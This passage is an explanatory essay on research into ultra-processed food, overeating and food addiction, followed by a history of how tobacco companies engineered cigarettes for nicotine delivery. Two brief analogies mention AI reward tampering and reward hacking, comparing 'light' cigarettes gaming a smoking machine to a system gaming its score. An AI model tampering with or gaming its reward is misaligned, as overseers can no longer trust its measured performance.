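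Traditional cooking produces such combinations, even if Fazzino and colleagues may be broadly right that they do not occur in nature. Most of the Italian foods that met the criteria for fat and sodium were cured meats and cheeses. Even toast with salted butter meets them, since fat typically provides nearly half its calories and sodium makes up about 0.5% of its weight.

### Is the idea circular?

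Ludwig (2026), an obesity researcher responding to a San Francisco lawsuit against food companies, objects in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* that "hyper-palatability" explains nothing. Foods are called hyper-palatable if they have nutrient combinations linked to overeating, and their palatability is then used to explain the overeating, though nobody has measured palatability separately. Ludwig also asks why home cooking with the same nutrients wouldn't have the same effect.

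He draws on a review by de Araujo, Schatzker and Small, *Rethinking food reward* (2020), which concludes that "palatability affects what one eats but does not reflect how much one eats." Someone might choose the tastier of two pizzas, for example, without eating more slices than they would have eaten of the other. If that is right, a company that improves its taste scores is mainly taking customers from its competitors, and it is much less clear that the company is making anyone fatter.

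The charge of circularity is partly fair. Fazzino's thresholds came from a review of how researchers had described hyper-palatable foods, so a trial can test separately whether foods that meet the thresholds lead to overeating. The 2024 British survey cites a reanalysis of Hall's trial in which hyper-palatability accounted for about 42% of the extra calories from food, and calories per gram for about 45%. The reanalysis could have found no link between the thresholds and overeating, so the link isn't true by definition. But the result doesn't show that pleasure caused the overeating, and if pleasure wasn't the cause, "hyper-palatable" is a misleading name.

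*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* criticizes the reanalysis for treating each meal as a unit, although people could choose how much of each dish on the tray to eat.

In *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy*, Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) reply to a different set of critics and defend the wider idea that companies engineer these foods for reward. They say taste is only one part of the design, and that the products are also quick to eat, heavily marketed and hard to resist for people who are stressed, short of time and surrounded by reminders of the food. They also argue that some of these foods are addictive.

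This makes the claim more about wanting food than liking it, which may be easier to defend. The equal pleasantness ratings in Hall's trial don't count against the idea that people crave some foods without especially enjoying them. The English trial offers some support, because cravings for savory food fell more on the minimally processed diet, and people found it easier to resist the foods they craved. Still, "engineered for reward" could become as circular as "hyper-palatable" if the only sign of high reward is that people eat a lot.

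### Calories per gram and speed of eating

*Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* argued soon after Hall's trial that more ordinary properties of the food could explain the result. One is energy density, or calories per gram. If people eat about the same weight of food each day, they get more calories from more energy-dense food.

Hall's own figures fit the idea that people eat a roughly constant weight of food. In the 19 people with complete energy measurements, average intake was about 2,960 calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and 2,490 on the unprocessed one. Their food and drink contained 1.36 and 1.09 calories per gram, respectively. That works out to roughly 2.2 kilograms a day on the ultra-processed diet and 2.3 on the unprocessed one, so people apparently ate slightly less by weight on the diet on which they gained weight. Constant weight is only a rough rule, though. *Time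 to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, which reanalyzed the meals from the same trial, reports that people are somewhat sensitive to calories when meals are energy-rich.

Hall's group then designed a trial to separate energy density from hyper-palatability. Each person eats four diets for a week each, according to CenterWatch's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, a copy of the registry entry. Hall described interim results from the first half of the participants in an interview with Bonnie Liebman of the magazine *Nutrition Action*:

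| Diet | Calories per gram | Hyper-palatable foods | Interim result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | Low | Few | Baseline |
| Ultra-processed | High | Many | About 1,000 more calories a day |
| Ultra-processed | High | Few | Overeating, perhaps by less |
| Ultra-processed | Low | Few | No overeating |

The last diet still contained plenty of dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers, so Hall doubts that additives contribute much to overeating. The interim results suggest that energy density (calories per gram) matters, and that hyper-palatable foods may add to its effect. The trial has no diet with low energy density and many hyper-palatable foods, so it can't show whether hyper-palatability alone makes people eat more.

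Eating speed is the other mundane property. Soft food needs little chewing, so people can swallow a lot of it before they start to feel full. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 adults in the Netherlands. Both diets were almost entirely ultra-processed and had the same number of calories per gram, but one consisted of foods that people eat quickly and the other of foods with textures that slow them down. Everyone spent two weeks on each diet. The researchers told participants the study was about protein, and only four guessed that it concerned texture or speed.

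People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet than on the fast one, and the difference did not shrink over the two weeks. They liked the two diets equally, rating both about 70 out of 100. This is good evidence that a company could change how much people eat without changing how much they enjoy it. The diets also differed in fat, which supplied 33% of the calories on the fast diet and 22% on the slow one. Adjusting for the fat on offer reduces the difference to 310 calories, which is still large.

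The same trial is some evidence against the strong version of the claim by de Araujo and colleagues, because people tended to eat more at the meals they liked more. Liking couldn't explain the difference in intake between the diets, since people liked both equally. So pleasure probably does affect how much people eat, even if texture and energy density can have large effects without it.

### Digestion and signals from the gut

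Ludwig thinks overeating is better explained by what food does in the body after people swallow it. Milling and refining break down the structure of grains and other plants, so their starch and sugar digest faster. He describes an experiment in which men ate two meals with the same calories, nutrients and sweetness, one with fast-digesting carbohydrate and one with slow. Four hours after the fast-digesting meal, the men were hungrier and had lower blood sugar than after the other, and the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in craving, was more active. On this view, even bland foods such as white bread can drive overeating.

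A 2026 trial in *Nature Metabolism* adds some support. Dolan (2026) reports in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* that adults produced substantially more insulin after an ultra-processed meal than after a whole-food meal matched on a dozen nutritional measures. The metabolic differences correlated with how people's brains responded to pictures of food. However, an insulin surge after one meal does not show that people will overeat for years.

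Hall's trial gives less support to the idea that swings in blood sugar make people eat more. His participants wore continuous glucose monitors, which showed no significant difference between the diets in average blood sugar or in how much it varied. If swings had caused most of the 508 extra calories, the monitors should probably have shown a difference.

Ultra-processed food may also disrupt the signals the gut sends to the brain, according to a theory that Hall and colleagues mention. This could make a food more reinforcing regardless of its taste or energy density. They found that PYY, a gut hormone that suppresses appetite, was higher after the unprocessed diet. But people had also eaten less and lost weight on that diet, and eating less could have raised the hormone. This explanation has the least direct evidence from the feeding trials of those discussed here.

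### What companies would have been optimizing

Each explanation implies that companies have been selecting for something different. If people overeat because the food is so pleasant, then taste panels are the evaluator, and projects like Moskowitz's search for the best Dr Pepper are a large part of the problem. This explanation would fit the reward-model analogy best, but the Dutch result counts against it, because people ate very different amounts of foods they liked equally.

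High energy density could be largely a by-product of making food cheap and durable. Half the weight of a typical ultra-processed item in the 2024 British survey was water, compared with three-quarters for minimally processed food, and drier food generally keeps longer and costs less to ship. For 2,000 calories a day, the ingredients for the ultra-processed meals in Hall's trial cost $106 a week, compared with $151 for the unprocessed meals. A company trying to minimize costs could therefore end up selling food that people overeat, without having looked for ways to exploit their tastes.

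Texture is a more ambiguous case. Companies may choose soft foods because people find them convenient, and a customer who finishes the packet sooner may also buy the next one sooner. The foods in Forde's slow diet were already on sale, and their ingredients cost about a euro a day more than those of the fast diet. So a company might be able to switch to textures that people eat more slowly without making the food much less liked, just as it can adjust a recipe near the flat top of a response surface, but a taste panel gives it no reason to.

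If engineered foods make people eat more mainly because they digest quickly, some of the pressure to make them came from nutrition policy. In 1990 the US government asked industry for at least 5,000 reduced-fat products, and Ludwig writes that companies replaced the fat with refined starch and sugar. The companies were partly optimizing for low fat content on the label, which officials had chosen as a proxy for health.

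A taste panel that sips and spits would miss signals from the gut, but a company that chose recipes by repeat purchases could select for those signals without knowing they exist.

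## Whether food can be addictive

Many people say they are addicted to chocolate or potato chips, and some researchers think this can be literally true. The feeding trials support only the weaker claim that ordinary people eat more on some diets than on others. An addicted person eats certain foods compulsively, despite wanting to stop and despite the harm. If food can be addictive, a company that chooses recipes by repeat sales might also be selecting for addictiveness.

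### The Yale Food Addiction Scale

Doctors diagnose addiction by asking about behavior, because no blood test or brain scan can establish it. DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, lists 11 symptoms of a substance use disorder, including cravings, withdrawal and failed attempts to quit. The diagnosis requires at least two of them within a year, along with significant distress or disruption to the person's life.

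The Yale Food Addiction Scale is a questionnaire that applies these criteria to food. The clinical psychologist Ashley Gearhardt and two colleagues published it in 2009, and it was revised in 2016 to match DSM-5. The current version has 35 questions. In *Development of the Modified Yale Food Addiction Scale Version 2.0*, Schulte and Gearhardt (2017) introduced a shortened version with 13 questions: one for each symptom, one about distress and one about problems in daily life.

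People say how often each thing happened over the past year, and each question has its own cutoff. Suppose an invented respondent, Anna, gives these answers on the short version:

| Problem | Anna's answer | Cutoff | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges for certain foods crowd out all other thoughts | Once a week | Once a week | Yes |
| Tries and fails to cut down | Two or three times a week | Two or three times a week | Yes |
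| Friends or family worry about her overeating | Once a month | Once a month | Yes |
| Feels sluggish or tired from overeating | Once a week | Two or three times a week | No |
| Eats until she feels ill | Once a month | Once a week | No |

Anna reports none of the other six symptoms, so she has three. She says that her eating distresses her two or three times a week, which is just often enough to count. When eating causes enough distress or disruption, two or three symptoms make a mild food addiction, four or five a moderate one, and six or more a severe one. Anna's is mild, but it would be moderate if she felt sluggish twice a week. If her eating distressed her only once a week and caused no serious problems in her daily life, she would not have a food addiction, however many symptoms she had.

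The number of questions also affects the result, because the full scale gives people several chances to report most symptoms. Schulte and Gearhardt scored the same 213 online volunteers with both scales. On the full scale, 15.0% of them had food addiction and 20 people were severe cases, compared with 13.1% and nine people on the short one.

### How many people meet the criteria

Gearhardt (2023), in *Social, clinical, and policy implications of ultra-processed food addiction*, estimates that 14% of adults and 12% of children are addicted to ultra-processed food, based on two reviews covering 281 studies in 36 countries. Gearhardt notes that the adult figure is similar to the rates for alcohol (14%) and tobacco (18%). *Ultra-Processed Food Addiction* (LaFata, Allison and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of 15% for young people.

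The rates are much higher in some groups of patients. Several of these figures come from the introduction to *A feasibility and acceptability study of liberate*, a trial of an online support program:

| Group | Share meeting the criteria | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | 14% | Gearhardt |
| Adults with obesity | 28% | LaFata and colleagues |
| People with type 2 diabetes | 30% | *A feasibility and acceptability study of liberate* |
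| People with anorexia | 55% | *A feasibility and acceptability study of liberate* |
| People with binge eating disorder | 63% | *A feasibility and acceptability study of liberate* |
| People with bulimia | 84% | *A feasibility and acceptability study of liberate* |

The anorexia figure is a reason for caution. People with anorexia eat too little, and LaFata and colleagues say the high scores in this group are probably false positives. Someone who is horrified at having eaten three cookies may sincerely report losing control, even if no observer would agree.

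### The argument for addiction

The case that food can be addictive has five main premises:

1. Some people lose control over how much they eat of certain foods.
2. They have intense cravings for those foods.
3. They get withdrawal symptoms when they cut down.
4. The foods affect the brain much as addictive drugs do.
5. The problem comes from an identifiable class of foods, rather than from eating in general.

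Loss of control and craving also occur in eating disorders. The case for food addiction as a separate condition therefore depends mostly on evidence about withdrawal, the brain and the foods themselves.

### Loss of control and craving

People who score high on the scale do seem to have trouble with food. LaFata and colleagues describe a 12-month weight-loss trial of 609 adults in which food addiction symptoms were the strongest psychosocial predictor of dropping out and of losing less weight. The scale could therefore be useful to doctors even if addiction turns out to be the wrong explanation.

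Critics reply that psychiatry already classifies much of this as binge eating disorder, in which people repeatedly eat a large amount of food within about two hours and feel unable to stop. *Systematic review of food addiction* concludes that food addiction is not an established concept and could be grouped with eating disorders of this kind.

Gearhardt answers that food addiction affects 14% of people and binge-type eating disorders only about 1%, so the existing diagnoses must miss most people who need help. LaFata and colleagues add that an addicted person might never binge but graze all day, like the many smokers who spread out their cigarettes. They acknowledge that nobody has data on how common this is.

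Schulte and Gearhardt measured both conditions in the same people and found more overlap than the comparison of 14% with 1% suggests. Of the 32 people who met the full scale's criteria for food addiction, 21 also met the criteria for bulimia or binge eating disorder on another questionnaire. About 20% of the sample met that questionnaire's criteria for an eating disorder, far more than 1%. Online volunteers may be unusual, but questionnaires may also identify more cases of both conditions than a clinician would. If the 1% figure comes from stricter methods, that difference could explain much of the gap between 14% and 1%.

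Many specialists in eating disorders think that dieting causes the cravings. According to *Abstinence-based treatment of comorbid eating disorders and ultra-processed food addiction*, their evidence includes findings that people pay unusual attention to high-calorie food when they weigh less than they once did. The scale may also partly measure dieting itself, because it counts failed attempts to cut down, which only people who have tried to cut down can report.

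Schulte and Gearhardt's results give this explanation mixed support. People who deliberately restricted their eating more did not report more symptoms, but those who had lost and regained at least 20 pounds five or more times averaged more than three symptoms, compared with fewer than one among people who had never done so. Repeated dieting might cause the symptoms or result from them.

### Withdrawal and the sugar experiments

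LaFata and colleagues describe surveys in which adults recalled headaches, irritability and cravings from the last time they cut down on highly processed food. Parents reported similar problems in their children. The symptoms were worst two to five days after cutting down and eased over the next week or two, much as tobacco withdrawal does.

All the human studies relied on people's memories, though, and there are other explanations for the reported symptoms. People who give up snacks often eat less overall, and hunger can make them irritable. People who give up cola also lose its caffeine, and *The battle over "food addiction"* (Lustig, 2025) lists headache and fatigue among the effects of caffeine withdrawal. A trial could test these explanations by removing the suspect foods while keeping calories and caffeine constant.

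Experiments on rats allow much more control. The best-known are by Nicole Avena and Bart Hoebel at Princeton University. In their usual procedure, rats go without food for about 12 hours a day, then get ordinary chow and a sugar solution for the other 12. Over several weeks, the rats begin to drink large amounts of the solution as soon as it arrives. If researchers then take the sugar away, or give the rats a drug that blocks opioid receptors, the rats become anxious and their teeth chatter. They also work harder for sugar after a period without it, and respond more strongly to amphetamine.

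Lustig, who openly supports the idea of food addiction, considers the criteria "clearly met in rodents." But sugar alone isn't enough to produce the signs of addiction, since rats that can drink it at any hour generally don't develop them. The feeding schedule that does produce them may better model someone who starves all day and binges at night than someone who keeps a bag of candy at their desk.

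Lustig also mentions an experiment in which rats preferred sweetness to cocaine. This shows that sweetness is very rewarding to rats, but an animal can prefer one thing to another without being addicted to either.

Other researchers have fed rats actual junk food. LaFata and colleagues report that in rats prone to obesity, junk food quickly changed receptors in the nucleus accumbens in a way that addictive drugs also do, while ordinary chow did not. The change came before the rats became obese, so obesity can't have caused it. This makes it more plausible that junk food causes craving, but it doesn't show that people become unable to stop eating it.

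### A milkshake in the brain scanner

People often argue that sugary, fatty food is addictive because it triggers a large release of dopamine in the brain. Gearhardt wrote in her 2023 article that refined carbohydrates and fats raise dopamine in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward, about as much as nicotine and alcohol do.

In *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this on 50 healthy young adults, ranging from lean to severely obese. The team included Kevin Hall, who ran the four-week feeding trial on the hospital ward. The researchers injected each person with a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes with the tracer, so less tracer binds when the brain releases more dopamine. The researchers scanned each person after an overnight fast and again half an hour after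 the person started drinking a 418-calorie vanilla milkshake.

Average binding in the striatum was 2.9 both before and after the milkshake. Darcey's team found no significant change in any part of the striatum, and no reliable link between a person's response and their body fat. *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum* (Carnell, Steele and colleagues, 2023) had reported a response to a very similar milkshake, but in only 11 people. Darcey's team suspect that such earlier findings were due to chance.

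Stimulant drugs typically reduce binding by 10% to 20%, and the new result makes an average response of that size very unlikely. Nicotine reduces it by only about 5%, and some studies have failed to detect even that. Darcey and colleagues think the milkshake's effect may be closer to nicotine's and too small to detect reliably. They may be too cautious, because two scans of the same person typically differ by about 6%, so the average change in 50 people should be accurate to about one percentage point. A drop of 5% would probably have shown up, unless responses to the milkshake varied far more than repeat scans usually do.

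But nicotine is highly addictive even though its effect on this test is small, so the size of a dopamine response is a poor measure of how addictive something is. This weakens the milkshake result as evidence against food addiction, as well as the argument that food must be addictive because it releases dopamine.

The study also has several gaps:

- The researchers excluded people with disordered eating, and the participants reported few signs of food addiction. An addicted person might respond differently.
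- The second scan started too late to measure the first taste, and it did not test how people respond to seeing or smelling a food they crave.
- There was no control group, as PsyPost's *A popular theory about ultra-processed foods and dopamine* points out.
- Sugar supplied only 17% of the milkshake's calories, and fat supplied 60%, so a sweeter food might have a different effect.

Binding fell in 29 people and rose in 21, a split that could easily arise by chance. The 29 rated the milkshake as more pleasant than the 21 did (73 out of 100 compared with 48) and wanted more of it. But across the whole group, neither rating was reliably related to the change in dopamine. People with larger apparent dopamine responses also tended to eat more cookies at a later buffet, but this link was also weak and exploratory.

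### The missing ingredient

People who report food addiction most often name pizza, chocolate, chips, cookies and ice cream, according to *Low carbohydrate and psychoeducational programs show promise*. "People aren't becoming addicted to apples or brown rice," Gearhardt said in the University of Michigan's *Ultraprocessed food addiction is a public health crisis* (2025).

She thinks it matters how a food mixes carbohydrate and fat and how fast the body absorbs it. An apple's calories come almost entirely from carbohydrate and a salmon's from protein and fat, whereas a chocolate bar has roughly equal calories from carbohydrate and fat. The body also absorbs processed food faster than foods like almonds, whose cells still hold much of their fat after chewing.

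The psychiatrist Johannes Hebebrand and his colleagues argue that no ingredient in food, except possibly caffeine, causes an addiction the way nicotine or alcohol does. They prefer the term "eating addiction", which treats the problem as a compulsive behavior, like gambling.

Gearhardt replies that an addictive chemical isn't enough to make a product addictive, since eggplants contain nicotine and nobody gets addicted to them. Dose and speed of delivery matter, and scientists still don't know exactly how much nicotine causes addiction. She is right that the active agent could be a combination of ingredients, but a theory that allows any combination is hard to test until it predicts which foods will be addictive.

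"Ultra-processed food" is an awkward category for picking out foods that may be addictive. Gearhardt acknowledges that it includes some products that are unlikely to be addictive, such as meat substitutes, and leaves out homemade cookies, which might be. The US government published a draft definition in December 2026, but Mayne (2026), in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods*, reports that the health secretary said it was for research. Klatt (2026), in *Paracelsus Weeps*, objects that the existing Nova system counts a food as ultra-processed if it contains any amount of certain additives. A trace of preservative is no reason to expect a food to be addictive. Klatt also says that many of Nova's problems remain in the draft.

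The Yale scale can't show which foods are responsible either, because its instructions prompt people to think of foods like pizza and chips. A fairer test would ask the same questions about many foods, without hinting at the answer, and check whether people report symptoms mainly for the foods predicted to cause them.

Whether the problem is called "food addiction" or "eating addiction" doesn't determine who is to blame. Lustig says it does, with the food industry at fault if food is addictive and the consumer at fault if eating is. But gambling is a behavioral addiction, and a casino can still design a slot machine to keep people playing.

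### Diagnostic status

Neither the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 nor the World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes food addiction. Lustig belongs to a working group that wants both organizations to recognize it. *Toward consensus* reports that 37 of 40 experts agreed on a statement calling the condition "ultra-processed food addiction". Two of the three who disagreed thought it was mainly a behavioral disorder. The agreement is weak evidence of what psychiatrists generally think, since people who join such a project are probably more sympathetic to the idea than most.

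Unwin, Wiss and Soto-Mota still called ultra-processed food addiction a "proposed disorder" in December 2025 (*Ultra-processed food addiction*). In May 2026, Vasiliu wrote that it had no formal diagnostic criteria or treatment guidelines (*Case management of ultra-processed food addiction*).

### Why the label matters

A diagnosis of food addiction could change how doctors treat people. Lustig says food addiction calls for giving up particular foods, whereas treatment for eating disorders doesn't put any food off-limits. If dieting causes some patients' cravings, telling them to avoid more foods could make the cravings worse.

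Calling food addictive could also affect policy. Gearhardt argues that recognizing cigarettes as addictive shifted attention from smokers' willpower to the conduct of tobacco companies, and helped the case for regulation. She hopes for a similar change with food.

But a company can exploit people's responses to food without addicting anyone. In the Dutch trial of eating speed, participants ate more on the quick-to-eat diet, though researchers had not selected them for compulsive eating. *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food* (Gearhardt, 2026) likewise emphasizes that these foods are clearly harmful whether or not they are addictive.

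Most of the harm could fall on people who aren't addicted. Suppose a product adds 200 unneeded calories a day to the diets of the 14% of adults who meet the scale's criteria, and 50 to everyone else's. Out of every 100 adults, the 14 who meet the criteria would together eat 2,800 extra calories a day, and the other 86 would eat 4,300.

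## How cigarettes were designed to deliver nicotine

Lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, so outsiders know more about what these companies intended than they usually do about food companies. In 1963, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1972, Philip Morris researcher William Dunn advised his colleagues to "think of the cigarette as a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine."

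The US government sued the tobacco industry in 1999 in *United States v. Philip Morris*. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in August 2006, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. She found that they had designed cigarettes to control nicotine precisely and to "provide doses of nicotine sufficient to create and sustain addiction", while publicly denying that smoking was addictive. Philip Morris said that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, but an appeals court upheld most of it in 2009.

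The ruling is strong evidence that the companies meant to keep people addicted, but weaker evidence that each design choice worked as intended. Researchers still disagree about whether some of them did.

### Dose and speed

Nicotine is rewarding only within a range of doses. Too low a dose has little effect, and too high a dose causes dizziness and nausea, so nicotine has something like a bliss point. *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food* (Gearhardt et al.) reports that most modern cigarettes contain between 1% and 2% nicotine by weight. By comparison, a person would have to eat at least ten kilograms of eggplant to get one milligram of nicotine.

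Speed matters because the brain tends to reinforce whatever a person did just before a reward arrived. Inhaled nicotine reaches the brain within seconds, so each puff is rewarded separately. Someone who smokes 15 cigarettes a day and takes ten puffs from each is rewarded about 55,000 times a year. The effect also fades quickly, and the irritability that follows gives the smoker a reason to light another cigarette.

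A nicotine patch often contains more nicotine than a cigarette but has very little potential for addiction. It releases the drug slowly through the skin, which supports the idea that faster delivery makes nicotine more addictive. However, a patch also lacks the taste, heat and ritual of smoking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

Many people dislike their first cigarette. Nicotine gets its effect by attaching directly to receptors in the brain, whereas the sugar in a sweet drink triggers a taste that evolved to detect it. The closer comparison in AI may be reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that produces its score rather than finding outputs that the mechanism rates highly.

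Gearhardt and her co-authors suggest that a mild response to nicotine might have helped early humans find nutritious plants, such as tomatoes, potatoes and peppers. This is doubtful, because those plants come from the Americas, which people reached long after the brain's reward system evolved.

### Standardizing the tobacco

Tobacco leaves vary in strength, so manufacturers blend them. They also grind leaf scraps into a pulp, mix in additives and binders, and form the result into sheets they can cut like leaf. This reconstituted tobacco lets them control a cigarette's nicotine, flavor and rate of burning.

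The companies maintained that they blended tobacco for taste. This is hard to separate from blending for nicotine, because nicotine produces some of the sensation in the mouth and throat. Kessler based the finding on what the companies knew and wrote about nicotine. A consistent product alone would not have shown that they wanted to addict anyone.

### Ammonia and the acidity of smoke

Some manufacturers add ammonia compounds to tobacco, which can make the smoke less acidic. Acidity affects the chemical form of nicotine. In acidic smoke, nearly all of the nicotine carries an electric charge. In less acidic smoke, more of it is uncharged, or "free-base", and this form evaporates and crosses membranes more easily. Chemists measure acidity by pH, where a higher number means less acid, and the share of nicotine in free-base form is roughly

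1 / (1 + 10^(8 − pH))

At a pH of 6, which is typical of cigarette smoke, about 1% of the nicotine is free-base. At 7, about 9% is.

In the 1970s, R.J. Reynolds investigated why Philip Morris's Marlboro was gaining on its brands. Reynolds researchers pointed to Marlboro's less acidic smoke, which they thought gave a stronger nicotine kick. Gearhardt and her co-authors call the use of ammonia one of the most significant changes to the cigarette, and say it makes nicotine easier for the body to absorb.

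Some toxicologists doubt that ammonia makes much difference to nicotine absorption. The fluid lining the lungs has a pH of about 7.4 and quickly neutralizes the small amount of acid in smoke. At that pH, about 20% of the nicotine is free-base, whatever the share was when the smoke left the cigarette. The lungs also have a large surface area and absorb most of the nicotine anyway. If they are right, ammonia may change how smoke feels in the throat more than how much nicotine reaches the blood.

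Kessler ordered the companies to publish "corrective statements" about their conduct. The one on cigarette design, reproduced in ASH's *Endgame Training Course*, lists adding ammonia among the ways the companies control the impact and delivery of nicotine, but says they add it to make cigarettes taste less harsh. Free-base nicotine makes smoke harsher, so any smoothing probably comes from something else, such as flavors that form when ammonia reacts with sugar. The documents are good evidence that companies thought ammonia mattered, but they don't show why it mattered or whether it makes cigarettes more addictive.

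### Menthol, sugar and other flavorings

New smokers often find smoke unpleasant, and internal documents describe ways to make it less hot, dry and harsh for them. Menthol helps by cooling the throat. According to Gearhardt and her co-authors, this lets people inhale more deeply and take in more nicotine, and people who smoke menthols have more trouble quitting.

The link between menthol and quitting is only a correlation, and menthol smokers may differ from other smokers in other ways. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022 and sent a final version to the White House in 2023. Christensen reports in *Trump administration withdraws proposed menthol ban* that the Biden White House never approved it after intense lobbying. The Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.

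Manufacturers have long used sugar, licorice and cocoa to mask tobacco's bitterness. Because most cigarettes contain similar amounts of nicotine, flavor is also one of the main ways to distinguish brands. Some filters contain a capsule that smokers can crush to release menthol or fruit flavor.

Added sugar improves the taste of cigarettes and may also make nicotine more rewarding, because burning sugar produces acetaldehyde. In the early 1980s, scientists at Philip Morris found that rats worked harder for nicotine and acetaldehyde together than for either alone. It is unclear whether added sugar has this effect on smokers, since tobacco produces plenty of acetaldehyde without it. Sugar also tends to make smoke more acidic, which counteracts ammonia, so a blend containing both can't have been designed only to maximize free-base nicotine.

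### "Light" cigarettes and the smoking machine

For decades, the US government rated cigarettes with a machine that took a 35-milliliter puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, and measured the tar and nicotine it collected. Companies could lower both numbers by making tiny holes in the filter, so that each puff drew in air along with smoke. They sold these cigarettes as "light" or "low-tar".

The tobacco in these cigarettes still contained as much nicotine as before, and smokers could get it by smoking differently. Suppose the machine takes ten puffs from a regular cigarette and collects 1 milligram of nicotine. If holes in the filter replace half of each puff with air, the machine collects 0.5 milligrams. But a smoker who takes 14 puffs of 50 milliliters gets the full milligram, along with about twice as much tar as the machine records. Smokers can also cover the holes with their fingers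 or lips, often without knowing the holes are there.

This case very closely resembles reward hacking in AI. The machine's score was supposed to represent what a smoker inhales. Designers found a feature that improved the score but did little for smokers, who, unlike the machine, took bigger puffs when they got less nicotine. Kessler found that the companies had known for decades that smokers compensated, yet had marketed these cigarettes as less harmful. She barred them from using terms such as "light" and "mild". In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission withdrew its support for the machine ratings.

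### Taking the nicotine out

A different approach is to make cigarettes from tobacco with hardly any nicotine, so that smokers can't get much from a cigarette however they puff on it. These cigarettes can also be used to test how much smoking depends on nicotine's reward. Donny, Denlinger and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Reduced-Nicotine Standards for Cigarettes*, gave free cigarettes for six weeks to 840 smokers who had no plans to quit in the next month. Some got their usual brand, and the rest got research cigarettes with different amounts of nicotine and weren't told how much.

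| Nicotine, milligrams per gram of tobacco | Cigarettes a day before the trial | Cigarettes a day in week 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual brand | 15.1 | 22.2 |
| 15.8 (like most commercial brands) | 15.7 | 21.3 |
| 5.2 | 16.1 | 20.8 |
| 2.4 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| 1.3 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| 0.4 | 15.4 | 14.9 |

In one trial, removing two-thirds of the nicotine from cigarettes made almost no difference to how much people smoked. People given cigarettes with 2.4 milligrams of nicotine or less smoked 23% to 30% fewer cigarettes than people given the 15.8-milligram version. They also scored lower on one of the trial's two measures of dependence, and those given the weakest cigarettes scored lower on both. People would have needed about 40 of the weakest cigarettes to get the nicotine in one normal cigarette, but they didn't try to make up for the missing nicotine, and they took in less smoke when the researchers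 measured their puffs.

The table also shows a weakness in the headline result. People given the weakest cigarettes smoked about as much as before the trial, while those given normal ones smoked about a third more, probably because the cigarettes were free. R Street Institute's *Randomized trial of reduced-nicotine standards for cigarettes* makes this criticism and adds that the participants seem to have been less dependent on nicotine than average smokers. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the trial shows that low nicotine kept people from smoking more when cigarettes were free, not that it made them cut down.

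People may have kept smoking 15 cigarettes a day with hardly any nicotine in them out of habit, since six weeks is a short time to unlearn a link between smoke and reward. Another reason is that between 73% and 81% of participants given reduced-nicotine cigarettes cheated by smoking at least one other cigarette during the trial, so they still got an occasional full dose.

The evidence on health and quitting is mixed. The groups didn't differ significantly in breath carbon monoxide or in a marker of exposure to one of the carcinogens in smoke. In the month after the trial, 35% of people who had smoked the weakest cigarettes said they had tried to quit, compared with 17% of those given the 15.8-milligram ones. But the weakest-cigarette group wasn't significantly more likely to have tried than people who had smoked their usual brand.

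Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Immediate vs Gradual Reduction in Nicotine Content of Cigarettes*, note that clinical studies have found larger drops in smoking when nicotine is cut at once rather than gradually. People with psychiatric problems might find low-nicotine cigarettes especially hard to tolerate. In *The effects of reduced nicotine content cigarettes on biomarkers of nicotine*, researchers lowered the nicotine in five steps over 18 weeks for smokers with a current or past anxiety or mood disorder. Of the 94 people in that group, 69 completed this part of the trial, compared with 74 of the 94 who smoked normal-strength research cigarettes. This suggests that most such smokers can tolerate the change, at least when they have volunteered for it.

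### The proposed cap on nicotine

*Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (FDA, January 2025) proposed a limit of 0.70 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco. This is about 4% of the level in Donny's normal-strength research cigarettes and falls between the levels in the two weakest versions he tested. It also matches a threshold that researchers Neal Benowitz and Jack Henningfield suggested in 1994 as low enough to make cigarettes nonaddictive.

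The limit would cover cigarettes, most cigars and pipe tobacco, but not e-cigarettes, nicotine pouches or premium cigars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigarette Nicotine Cuts Proposed in Last-Minute FDA Rule*. Leaving out products that don't burn makes sense if the aim is to reduce disease, because most of the harm from smoking comes from the smoke rather than the nicotine. Smokers who still want nicotine could get it from a less harmful product.

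US law lets the FDA lower nicotine in tobacco products but not eliminate it. Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* reports that cigarette makers argue 0.70 milligrams is practically zero. A cap could also create a black market in normal cigarettes. The cheating in Donny's trial is weak evidence of this risk, although participants could buy normal cigarettes in any shop.

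The public comment period ended in September 2025, and the FDA does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The limit would take effect two years after a final rule, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *FDA Seeks Comments on its Proposed Rule on Tobacco Product Standard* (2025). An earlier version of the plan, announced in 2018, ended the next year when the head of the FDA left.

### Nicotine salts, pouches and analogues

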